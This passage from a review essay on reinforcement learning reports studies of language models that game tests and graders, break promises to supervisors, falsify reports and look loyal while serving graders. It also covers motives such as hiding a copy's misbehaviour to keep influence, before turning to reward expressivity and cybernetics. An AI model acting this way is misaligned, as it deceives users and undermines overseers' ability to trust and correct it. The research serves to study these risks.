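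A model's written reasoning can't settle the dispute. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may mean only that it wants to do well, may be copying how people write about AI, or may want reward as a means to something else.

### Motives that earn the same score

The selection argument also applies to goals other than reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how a motive survives training. The motive leads to an action, the action earns reward, the reward strengthens the motive, and the motive then influences what the model does after its release. An agent could aim at any of the later steps in this chain and score about equally well. Redwood calls such agents *fitness-seekers*.

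The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. A more selfish agent might care only about the return that follows its current action. If a language model receives a single undiscounted reward at the end of the episode, the same return follows every action, so these two agents behave identically and training can't distinguish them. An *influence-seeker* wants to remain the model that people use, even if that means giving up reward.

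Details of the algorithm can favour one motive over another. For example, GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, so an enormous reward may strengthen an action no more than a fairly large reward does. Training would then favour an agent that sought the most reinforcement over one that took big risks for enormous rewards.

These motives carry different risks. Redwood proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in a sealed-off computer. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers then don't release it. An influence-seeker should refuse, because it would lose its influence by accepting. A reward-seeker that monitors a copy of itself will probably report the copy's misbehaviour if reporting earns reward, whereas an influence-seeker might stay silent so that developers don't withdraw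 the model. An agent that cares only about its present action might be the least likely to seize power, since it could hardly do so in one action.

The honest test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who train against the result may teach the model to distrust such offers. They may also replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker that passes the test. Redwood worries that competition will push companies to keep training until the visible signs disappear. Redwood's argument is theoretical, and it expects real models to have a mixture of motives, some of which may matter only when the model thinks it is no longer in training.

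### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of this dispute experimentally. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that scores well without representing the grader doesn't count as reward-seeking. Their use of "grader" also includes tests given after training and systems that monitor the model in use.

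The obvious test for reward-seeking is to tell the model what the grader wants and see whether it obeys. This sometimes works. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the study, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Other models recognized such set-ups as tests. One sided with the user because it thought graders would reward this, so it looked loyal to the user while still trying to satisfy graders.

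The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them to predict thousands of articles, memos and transcripts written by another language model. These documents described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing Python code. They never showed an AI acting on the grader's preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The preferences covered three harmless matters of style: single or double quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors.

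An early version of the experiment described only one party's preference, and it failed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leaders must want the law obeyed, and adopted the style to please them. Similarly, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users share the grader's taste.

To prevent this, the final version sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers style f while another party D, such as the users, prefers the opposite style ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in style f, then

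grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

Made-up figures show how different kinds of model would score:

| Model | R, grader prefers f | R, users prefer f | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows the users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Likes style f anyway | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Uses both styles because it has read about both | 50% | 50% | 0 |

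A model that wants to please users can no longer assume that they agree with the grader. A model's preference for one style cancels out, as does the effect of having just read a lot about that style. Højmark and colleagues average the log-odds of the rates, ln[R/(1 − R)], instead of the rates themselves, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

### The grader gap during training

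The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different times, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three styles, both directions, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. They then examined the style of the code each copy wrote in 14 sets of tasks.

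The gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whichever party the grader was paired with. In the statistical analysis, the probability that the average gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounded to 1.000 in all three cases. The gaps changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

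Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, which could have produced a larger gap without any change in motive. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, but this left very few answers from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% in each of ten sets of tasks. The researchers also asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed. The late checkpoint rated them slightly less realistic, by about the same amount for every party, so the grader's documents had apparently not become more convincing than the others.

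A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain tool, which it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
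|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Reading that its leaders demanded honesty barely reduced this rate, but reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report to regulators.

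This evidence bears on Turner's argument. The documents changed the model's belief about the grader, and its behaviour changed as a result, even though they never rewarded it for keeping a promise or using a quotation mark. An agent with only reinforced habits would not respond this way.

### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

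They also tested two models that Redwood had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one of the three styles, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had independently judged that Kimi learned to seek reward more slowly. The documents never mentioned cheating, so training a model to cheat seems to have made it more sensitive to graders in general.

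The increase during training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the method failed. More capable models might detect implanted beliefs. The final o3 might also behave differently, because these checkpoints had no safety training.

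The method also can't show why a model follows the grader, because two different motives would produce the same gap. The model might value a high score in itself, or it might pursue one as an *instrumental goal*, a goal that helps it reach another, such as preventing its developers from changing it.

### Learning to predict the evaluator

A model can't satisfy its grader on purpose unless it can predict what the grader accepts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how this ability develops. They used GRPO to train language models on programming problems, with rewards based on an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. A complete set of tests, not used for the reward, showed whether each program worked. At regular intervals during training, they gave the model the same set of programs and asked it whether each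 one was correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how an incorrect program might pass. Two other language models scored the answers.

Their main model could judge correctness from about step 27, predict the tests from step 47, and explain how to exploit them from step 103. It began to cheat frequently only at step 164, where "frequently" means in at least a quarter of its programs in two checks in a row. These abilities helped to forecast cheating. Checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time but scored high on all three abilities were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already cheated 15 to 30% of the time but scored low.

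Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward partway through training without informing the model. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model moved to the one that remained. When they rewarded it according to the complete tests, it mostly stopped using the loopholes but kept its knowledge of them. Cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's ability to explain the loopholes hardly changed. After they restored the faulty tests, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

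The model also used the three abilities when it cheated. Removing the directions in its activations that corresponded to them reduced cheating by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on ordinary programming questions fell only from 61% to 59%. But the removal also increased the number of programs that failed even the faulty tests.

These results concern the ability to tell what a test checks, which is also useful to an honest programmer. The model's behaviour did change when the reward changed, but through further training, which is how Turner says reward works. Højmark and colleagues provide better evidence of a motive, because they changed behaviour by changing only what the model believed. The two studies fit together if a model first learns to predict its grader and then, with more training, relies more on those predictions when choosing what to do. Nobody has yet tracked both changes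 in the same training run.

### Telling the motives apart

Turner was right that agents trained by reinforcement learning are not reward-seekers by definition. The coin agent was trained on reward and shows no sign of seeking it, and a program with hard-coded test answers is poor evidence that its author wanted reward. But a language model can choose its actions by what it thinks a grader wants, and this tendency grew during at least one large training run. Turner's original definition did not require tampering, and the model that answered 4 gave up its task to satisfy a grader, as a reward optimizer would. However, the researchers picked that example by hand, so it doesn't show that the model would do this reliably. Turner's 2025 prediction sets a stricter standard. To prove it wrong, a model would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also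 try to influence the reward signal itself. Neither 2026 study found this.

His critics, for their part, should concede that following a grader is different from valuing reward. Researchers could adapt the contrastive method to investigate the difference. One copy of a model would learn that developers release the models that score highest, and the other that they retire them. The researchers could then give the second copy a credible version of Redwood's honest test. Different motives predict different results:

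| What the model wants | If high scorers face retirement | If offered control of its reward, followed by retirement |
|---|---|---|
| To complete the task | Does the task | Declines |
| To pass the grader's checks | Still satisfies the grader | Probably declines |
| Reward for its own sake | Still satisfies the grader | Accepts |
| Influence after training | Stops trying to score highly | Declines |

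If models reliably accepted the offer, that would be strong evidence against Turner's prediction. If they followed the grader but declined the offer, Turner would be right about reward in the narrow sense, but training would still have taught the models to put the grader ahead of the people they work for, as his critics claim.

Even a model that accepted might only be imitating what it had read about AI. To test this, researchers could remove descriptions of reinforcement learning and misbehaving AI from the pretraining text and repeat the reward training. If the model still came to seek reward, those descriptions could not be the cause.

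## Can every goal be written as a reward?

An agent's designers first have to turn what they want into a reward function. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that they always can. According to his *reward hypothesis*, we can usefully describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as the attempt to maximize the expected sum, over time, of a single number that the agent receives, called the reward.

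*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the stronger claim that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. It argues that a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them, and the social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

Either claim could be true without the other. The reward hypothesis concerns only what a reward can express, so it could hold even if no training method turned the right reward into a capable agent. Agents might also become intelligent by maximizing rewards even if some goals could not be written as rewards.

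### Which preferences have a reward

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Abel and Ho therefore compare rewards to expressions in a language and take the meaning of a reward function to be the way it ranks policies. Whether every goal can be written as a reward then depends on which rankings a reward function can produce.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave an exact answer. They start from preferences between *histories*, the sequences of everything an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They count one policy as better than another if, from some time onwards, its results are always preferable. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four of these come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar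 Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- *Completeness*: for any two outcomes, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare breaks this condition. That isn't indifference. A person who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will choose whichever comes with a free biscuit, but a small bonus doesn't settle a conflict between justice and mercy.
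- *Transitivity*: preferences don't go round in circles. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original apple.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is just the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing added to both options, so these people break the condition. This is a version of the Allais paradox.
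- *Continuity*: if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A parent who would drive across town to save $20, but only if the risk of a fatal accident were exactly zero, breaks this condition.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions exactly when some utility function u represents them, meaning that the preferred gamble always has the higher average utility. Designers could then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward might depend on everything that has happened since the start, whereas standard algorithms use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action.

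The fifth condition, which concerns time, closes this gap. Take a single step t and place it in front of a history h. The utility of the longer history must be

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step. If A and B are two possible futures, it follows that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

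A first step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but can't change which one is better. Someone who usually prefers curry to pizza for dinner, but prefers pizza after having curry for lunch, breaks this condition. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

### A goal without a Markov reward

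Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple goals that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot gives a patient one pill, either red or blue, every morning and evening. The patient needs one of each colour per day, in either order, and two of the same colour are dangerous. The state contains only the time of day.

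A Markov reward then consists of four numbers: M(red) and M(blue) for the morning, and E(red) and E(blue) for the evening. Ignoring discounting, the possible schedules earn these daily totals:

| Schedule | Acceptable | Daily reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | M(red) + E(blue) |
| Blue, then red | Yes | M(blue) + E(red) |
| Red, then red | No | M(red) + E(red) |
| Blue, then blue | No | M(blue) + E(blue) |

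The two acceptable schedules together earn the sum of all four numbers, and so do the two dangerous ones. The acceptable schedules therefore can't both earn more than both dangerous ones, whatever the numbers are. Discounting doesn't help, because it reduces both evening rewards by the same factor.

The designers could avoid the problem by choosing one acceptable schedule. Skalse and Abate note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A reward of 1 for red in the morning and 1 for blue in the evening gives "red, then blue" a total of 2. But it gives 1 to each dangerous double dose and 0 to the harmless "blue, then red". A partly trained robot that gave blue and then red would get more reward by switching to a double dose. Since training on complex tasks rarely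 reaches the best policy, Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one.

Such cases also occur among randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested such sets in small worlds, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward. Their method for checking this also constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists.

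### Adding memory

The pill robot's goal violates the condition about time. The better pill for the evening is whichever color wasn't chosen in the morning. The morning pill therefore determines which of the two futures is better, and no discount between 0 and 1 can reverse their order in this way.

The designers can fix this by including the morning's pill in the state. "Evening after red" and "evening after blue" are then different states, so the designers can reward blue after red and red after blue. If each correct evening pill earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, both acceptable schedules earn 1 a day and both dangerous ones earn 0.

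Many everyday tasks need the same treatment. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), a robot should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. The paper's algorithms let an agent learn what it needs to remember by comparing records of episodes that led to a reward with records of those that didn't.

Designers can also specify the memory by hand with a *reward machine*, a small set of internal states that change as events occur and determine the current reward. The coffee robot's machine needs two states, "nobody is waiting" and "someone is waiting". A request moves it from the first to the second, and a delivery moves it back and earns the reward. But reward machines can't express goals about endless sequences, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*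 (2026). Linear temporal logic, a formal language, can express such goals, for example returning to a charging point again and again forever.

Other ways of specifying an objective also have limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them and proves that reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express tasks that the other two can't. The most expressive methods can represent everything the less expressive methods can, but they are probably too hard to optimize in general.

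### Trade-offs, gambles and possibilities

Skalse and Abate identify three kinds of goal that Markov rewards usually can't express. One kind combines several objectives. Suppose a robot has ten loads of food to deliver to two villages, and its goal is to maximize the smaller of the two villages' expected supplies. Tossing a coin for each load gives each village five loads on average, so it is better than sending everything to either village, which leaves the other with nothing.

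A single reward could give weight w₁ to each load for one village and w₂ to each load for the other. The coin-tossing policy then earns 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is halfway between the 10w₁ and 10w₂ that the one-sided policies earn, so it can never earn more than both. Skalse and Abate prove that weighted sums are the only way to replace several rewards with one while keeping the ranking of policies. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward therefore can't express strict priorities, such as that a taxi should be as safe as possible and only then as fast as possible.

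Another kind of goal involves avoiding risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of a designer who prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. One way to model this preference is to maximize the average square root of the return. The guaranteed return then scores √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble scores √11/2 ≈ 1.66.

For a single gamble, the designer could replace the rewards with their square roots, but this stops working when rewards add up over time. If the agent has already collected 100, the certain option gives √105 = 10.25, while the gamble gives an average of (√111 + √100)/2 = 10.27. The agent should now accept a gamble it should have refused at the start. A Markov reward can't produce both choices if the state doesn't include the total so far. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, the only way to change the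 reward without changing how it ranks histories is to rescale the return and add a constant. Neither change makes an agent more cautious.

Their proof covers every imaginable sequence of states and actions. In a particular world, many of these sequences are impossible, and a designer who knows which ones may be able to write a suitable reward. But that reward might fail in a different world.

The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call *modal*, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start", which a robot can obey without ever going back. Suppose two buildings have the same rooms, but in one of them the storeroom door locks behind anyone who enters. Walking into the storeroom violates the instruction only in the building with the locking door. An ordinary reward function gives that step the same reward in both buildings.

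For any one building, the designers can write an ordinary reward by listing every place from which the robot couldn't get back. Skalse and Abate prove that this is always possible, but that no single ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal goal in every environment. They object that making such a list requires detailed knowledge of the environment, when much of the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents work in places their designers don't know. They add that someone might want a modal goal for a robot trained in an imperfect simulation, because the robot will be safer in reality if it avoids places from which it could quickly get into danger, as well as the dangerous places themselves.

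### Do these examples refute the hypothesis?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the state left out necessary information in each case. Adding a record of the morning's pill, the total so far or a sensor that detects whether the way back is open would make a suitable Markov reward possible. The state can even include facts about the agent. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes an agent that chooses its own goals, and notes that an ordinary decision process with a larger state can represent the same problem.

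This reply works for any preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, because the state can always include the entire history. But the agent then has to learn what to do in every state, and thirty days of two-colour pills, given twice a day, have 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible histories. The pill robot needs to remember only one pill. The reply also makes the hypothesis less informative. If designers may put anything into the state, they still have to decide what it should contain, which may be the hardest part of specifying the goal, and in the modal case someone also has to build the sensor.

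Another option is to keep several rewards separate. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) solves the two-state example this way, without adding memory. Each blue pill earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and each red pill earns 0 on both. A schedule is acceptable if its return is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. With γ = 0.9, the return on the first reward is 4.7 for "red, then blue", 5.3 for "blue, then red", 0 for all red and 10 for all blue. The return on the second reward is the negative of the first, so all red fails the first threshold, all blue fails the second, and the other two schedules pass both. Miura proves that thresholds of this kind can separate any acceptable set of deterministic policies from the rest, unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one behave identically in practice.

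The result doesn't extend to policies that act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to give each pill has an expected return of 5, so it passes both thresholds, although it gives a dangerous double dose on half of all days. Adding more rewards of this kind can't exclude it, because its expected return is always the average of the two acceptable schedules' returns. Memory can be added to exclude it, because the robot then earns only half as much as either schedule.

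*Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues for several rewards as a better basis for general intelligence. But the agent still needs a rule for trading them off. Thresholds are one such rule, and Bowling and colleagues show that maximizing one reward while keeping the average of another above a threshold can break independence. If a taxi company limits only the average risk of its trips, for example, whether a taxi may take a dangerous shortcut can depend on how safe its other possible routes would have been. (Cybernetic accounts, which the next section discusses, replace rewards with set points.)

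A third reply is that preferences that no reward can express are irrational, so they don't count as goals. This is convincing for circular preferences and fairly strong for the Allais paradox. Someone who chose the 20% chance of $4,000 and then learned that the 75% risk of getting nothing had passed would face the original choice and want to switch. Bowling and colleagues add that evidence that people choose irrationally doesn't show that their goals are irrational, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well.

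The reply is weaker against people who find some values incomparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same currency. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. They conclude that writing a reward means accepting all five conditions and that designers should check whether these suit the goal, but not that designers should stop using rewards. The reply doesn't work at all against the pill robot, because there is nothing irrational about wanting one pill of each colour.

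### When a reward exists but doesn't work

Even if a suitable reward exists, it may be hard to write. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that a kitchen robot could maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils, pets and children. The example shows that "cleanliness" omits most of what the family wants. Glukhov accepts that designers could add the missing constraints to the reward, but they would have to check them again for each new pet or toddler. The example does little to refute the claim that maximizing reward produces intelligence, since such a robot could be very intelligent.

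Designers can also make the mistake of rewarding something that people want only as a means to something else, as they did with the bonus for picking up the key in the treasure world. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write exactly, so agents always optimize an approximation. Automatic methods don't remove the difficulty. Abel, Dabney and colleagues' algorithm needs a complete description of the world and a list of the acceptable policies, and even a world with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies.

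Finally, an agent trained on a correct reward may still learn a different goal, as the agent that ran past the coin did. All three problems can affect the pill robot, and each needs a different solution. If the robot's state contains only the time of day, no Markov reward expresses the goal, and the designers have to add memory. If the state includes the morning's pill but the designers forget that the patient sometimes refuses to take it, a suitable reward exists, but they have written the wrong one and need to correct it. If the reward is correct but the morning's pill was red throughout training, the robot may have learned to give blue every evening. It will then give a double dose on the first day that begins with blue, and the designers need to vary the morning's pill during training.

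## What do cybernetic accounts put in place of reward?

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s. It explains purposeful behaviour without any score, as the work of a system that acts to keep some variable near a particular level, called the *set point*, by responding to the gap between the two. Some supporters of cybernetics propose this as a replacement for reward.

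### Acting on an error

A thermostat measures a room's temperature with a sensor and compares the reading with the set point. The difference, called the *error signal*, determines the heat output, which changes the next reading. Engineers call this *negative feedback* because the output works against the error. If a room is 4 degrees too cold and the heater corrects half the error each minute, the error shrinks from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5.

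Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used this mechanism to define purpose. Their paper grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the system stands in a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movement has no final condition. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the current error. This answered the old objection that explaining behaviour by its purpose makes the future cause the past, since the torpedo turns because of where the target is now.

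Feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. If the heater corrects two and a half times the error, a room that is 4 degrees too cold becomes 6 degrees too hot, then 9 too cold, then 13.5 too hot. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such oscillations to those of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

An error signal and a reward can both be single numbers, but the error reaches the system while it acts, and its sign shows which way to correct. A reward measures only how well things went, and a trained policy acts without it. But a thermostat works only because its builder already knew that heaters warm rooms. A system built without such knowledge has to learn which outputs reduce its error, and the 1943 definition doesn't explain how.

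Error control also acts late, because some error must occur before the system responds to it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call pure error control a primitive method for this reason. They give the example of a cow. Part of its brain generates heat when its blood cools, but in an ice-cold wind its blood warms up without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

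### Controlling perceptions

*A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (1960) was an early statement of the theory that William Powers later set out in his book *The Control of Perception*. Powers claimed that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. A driver in a crosswind keeps the car in the middle of the lane by adjusting the steering as much as necessary.

Let p be the car's perceived position, r the position the driver wants, d the push of the wind and o the effect of steering. Then p = o + d. If the driver steers in proportion to the error, o = K(r − p), where K is the strength of the correction. Solving the two equations gives

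p = (Kr + d)/(1 + K).

With r = 0 and K = 99, a wind that would push the car 100 cm to the right leaves it only 1 cm off centre, because the steering moves it 99 cm back to the left. When the wind changes direction, the steering does too, but the car's position hardly changes. Someone who recorded only the driver's hands would learn much more about the wind than about the driver's goal. To find the goal, an experimenter can disturb a variable and check whether it moves much less than it would if nothing were controlling it.

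A designer who rewarded particular steering movements would therefore train a bad driver, since the right movement depends on the wind. Rewarding closeness to the centre of the lane, which is a single number, would work. But the driver needs to perceive more than that number, because it is the same whether the car is 50 cm to the left or 50 cm to the right, and the driver has to know which side the car is on.

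### How much variety a regulator needs

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a limit on all regulators, called the law of requisite variety. In Ashby's words, "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of distinguishable possibilities.

Suppose the weather cools a room by anything from 0 to 8 whole degrees, which makes nine possibilities, and the heater has three settings that add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. With the best choice of setting each day, the room still ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees below its set point. No other choice could leave fewer than three outcomes. At least one setting has to serve three or more kinds of weather, and each kind leads to a different temperature. Holding the room at exactly one temperature takes nine settings. The general formula, as Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it, is

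V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes. K is the variety that passive buffers, such as insulation, absorb. In the example, K is 0 and the limit is log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which corresponds to three outcomes.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the law to AI agents. The law doesn't rule out steering an agent through a complicated world with one number, because it counts the agent's possible responses. A network trained on a single reward can learn nine responses to nine kinds of weather if it observes the weather. The law would limit the agent if the reward were its only input, because "2 degrees off" calls for heating on some days and cooling on others. The law also limits how much a trainer can convey at once. A single pass-or-fail grade can choose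 between only two policies, though 20 such grades could in principle choose among about a million.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby claim that a regulator can control a system well only if it is a model of what it controls. In their set-up, the regulator responds to the system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. They count a regulator as optimal if its outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy.

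Suppose a regulator responds to cold weather sometimes with high heat and sometimes with low heat, producing different temperatures. It could make its outcomes less varied by favoring the response that produces the more common temperature. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that have different outcomes in the same state. If several responses have the same outcome, the simplest optimal regulator uses just one. It thus assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this assignment a model of the system.

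Erdogan objects in *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* that this assignment would be called a policy in reinforcement learning. The rule "heat when cold, cool when hot" counts as a model here, although it doesn't predict what would happen if one cooled a cold room. Erdogan worked from a tutorial, but the original proof supports this reading. The measure of success is also odd, because a heater that kept the room at exactly −10 degrees would count as perfect.

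The theorem doesn't even cover every good regulator, because it allows optimal ones that are needlessly complicated and aren't models, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove a version that covers all of them, but accept that some of the resulting models are trivial. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer lists the states the environment could be in while regulation continues. These lists change as a reasoner's beliefs would, so the observer can interpret the regulator as having a model. Even a doorstop passes this test, although it has only one internal state and so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues don't conclude that designers must start by building a model.

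Neither version is an argument against training with a single number. A model-free agent satisfies Conant and Ashby's theorem once it has learned the best response to each state. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers probabilities from an agent's choices among many goals, implies far more about what the agent must know. So does the internal model principle of control engineering, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) presents as the rigorous counterpart of Conant and Ashby's claim. Under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, to cancel a regular daily swing in temperature, the controller needs its own 24-hour oscillation.

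### The mouse with two levers

*The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, argues against reward more directly. It explains the mind as a collection of "governors", control systems that each defend one set point. The fourth part describes a hypothetical mouse that learns only from reward and punishment. Its cage has a red lever that warms the cage and a blue lever that cools it.

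When the cage is too hot, the mouse tries the red lever, gets hotter and gives that lever a value of −1. The blue lever cools the cage and gets +1. The mouse keeps pressing blue until the cage is too cold, and the blue lever's value then falls to 0. The freezing mouse now presses neither lever, because the red one, which would warm it, still has a value of −1. Slime Mold Time Mold concludes that "value is absurd", since the blue lever lowers the temperature and that is good only when the cage is too hot.

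The argument works against a learner that stores one value per lever. Q-learning stores a value for each action *in each state*, and the mouse's state includes the temperature. Suppose the set point is 20 degrees, each press changes the temperature by 1 degree, and the reward is the number of degrees by which the mouse gets closer to the set point. Leaving later rewards aside, the mouse would learn these values:

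| Temperature | Red lever | Blue lever | No press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 22 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

This mouse warms a cold cage, cools a hot one and otherwise leaves the levers alone.

Slime Mold Time Mold anticipates this answer and objects that the mouse would need thousands of values, with separate ones for sunny and cloudy days, for when it is bored, and for when the lab technicians are talking too loudly. The second objection is that the mouse couldn't apply what it learned in one situation to another. Both objections apply to a table that treats every detail as a new state. But the weather and the technicians' voices don't change what the levers do, so the state can leave them out. A neural network can also generalize from 22 degrees to 23, as the goal-conditioned networks described earlier generalize across goals. The proposed alternative doesn't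 avoid the problem, because each governor runs Q-learning with its own table of states and actions.

### When the set point moves

The argument gets stronger if the set point can change. Suppose an infection makes the mouse prefer 24 degrees. At 22 degrees, its table still favours the blue lever, which is now the wrong one. The mouse could relearn the table through many uncomfortable episodes. If it had trained with many set points and could sense the current one, it could treat the set point as part of the state, like the goal input of a goal-conditioned policy. Or, if it had learned that red adds a degree and blue removes one, it would press the correct lever immediately.

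Slime Mold Time Mold is right that this last kind of knowledge is more flexible. It resembles the stored forecasts of treasure in the first section. But the agent that stored those forecasts still used values, which it calculated when needed.

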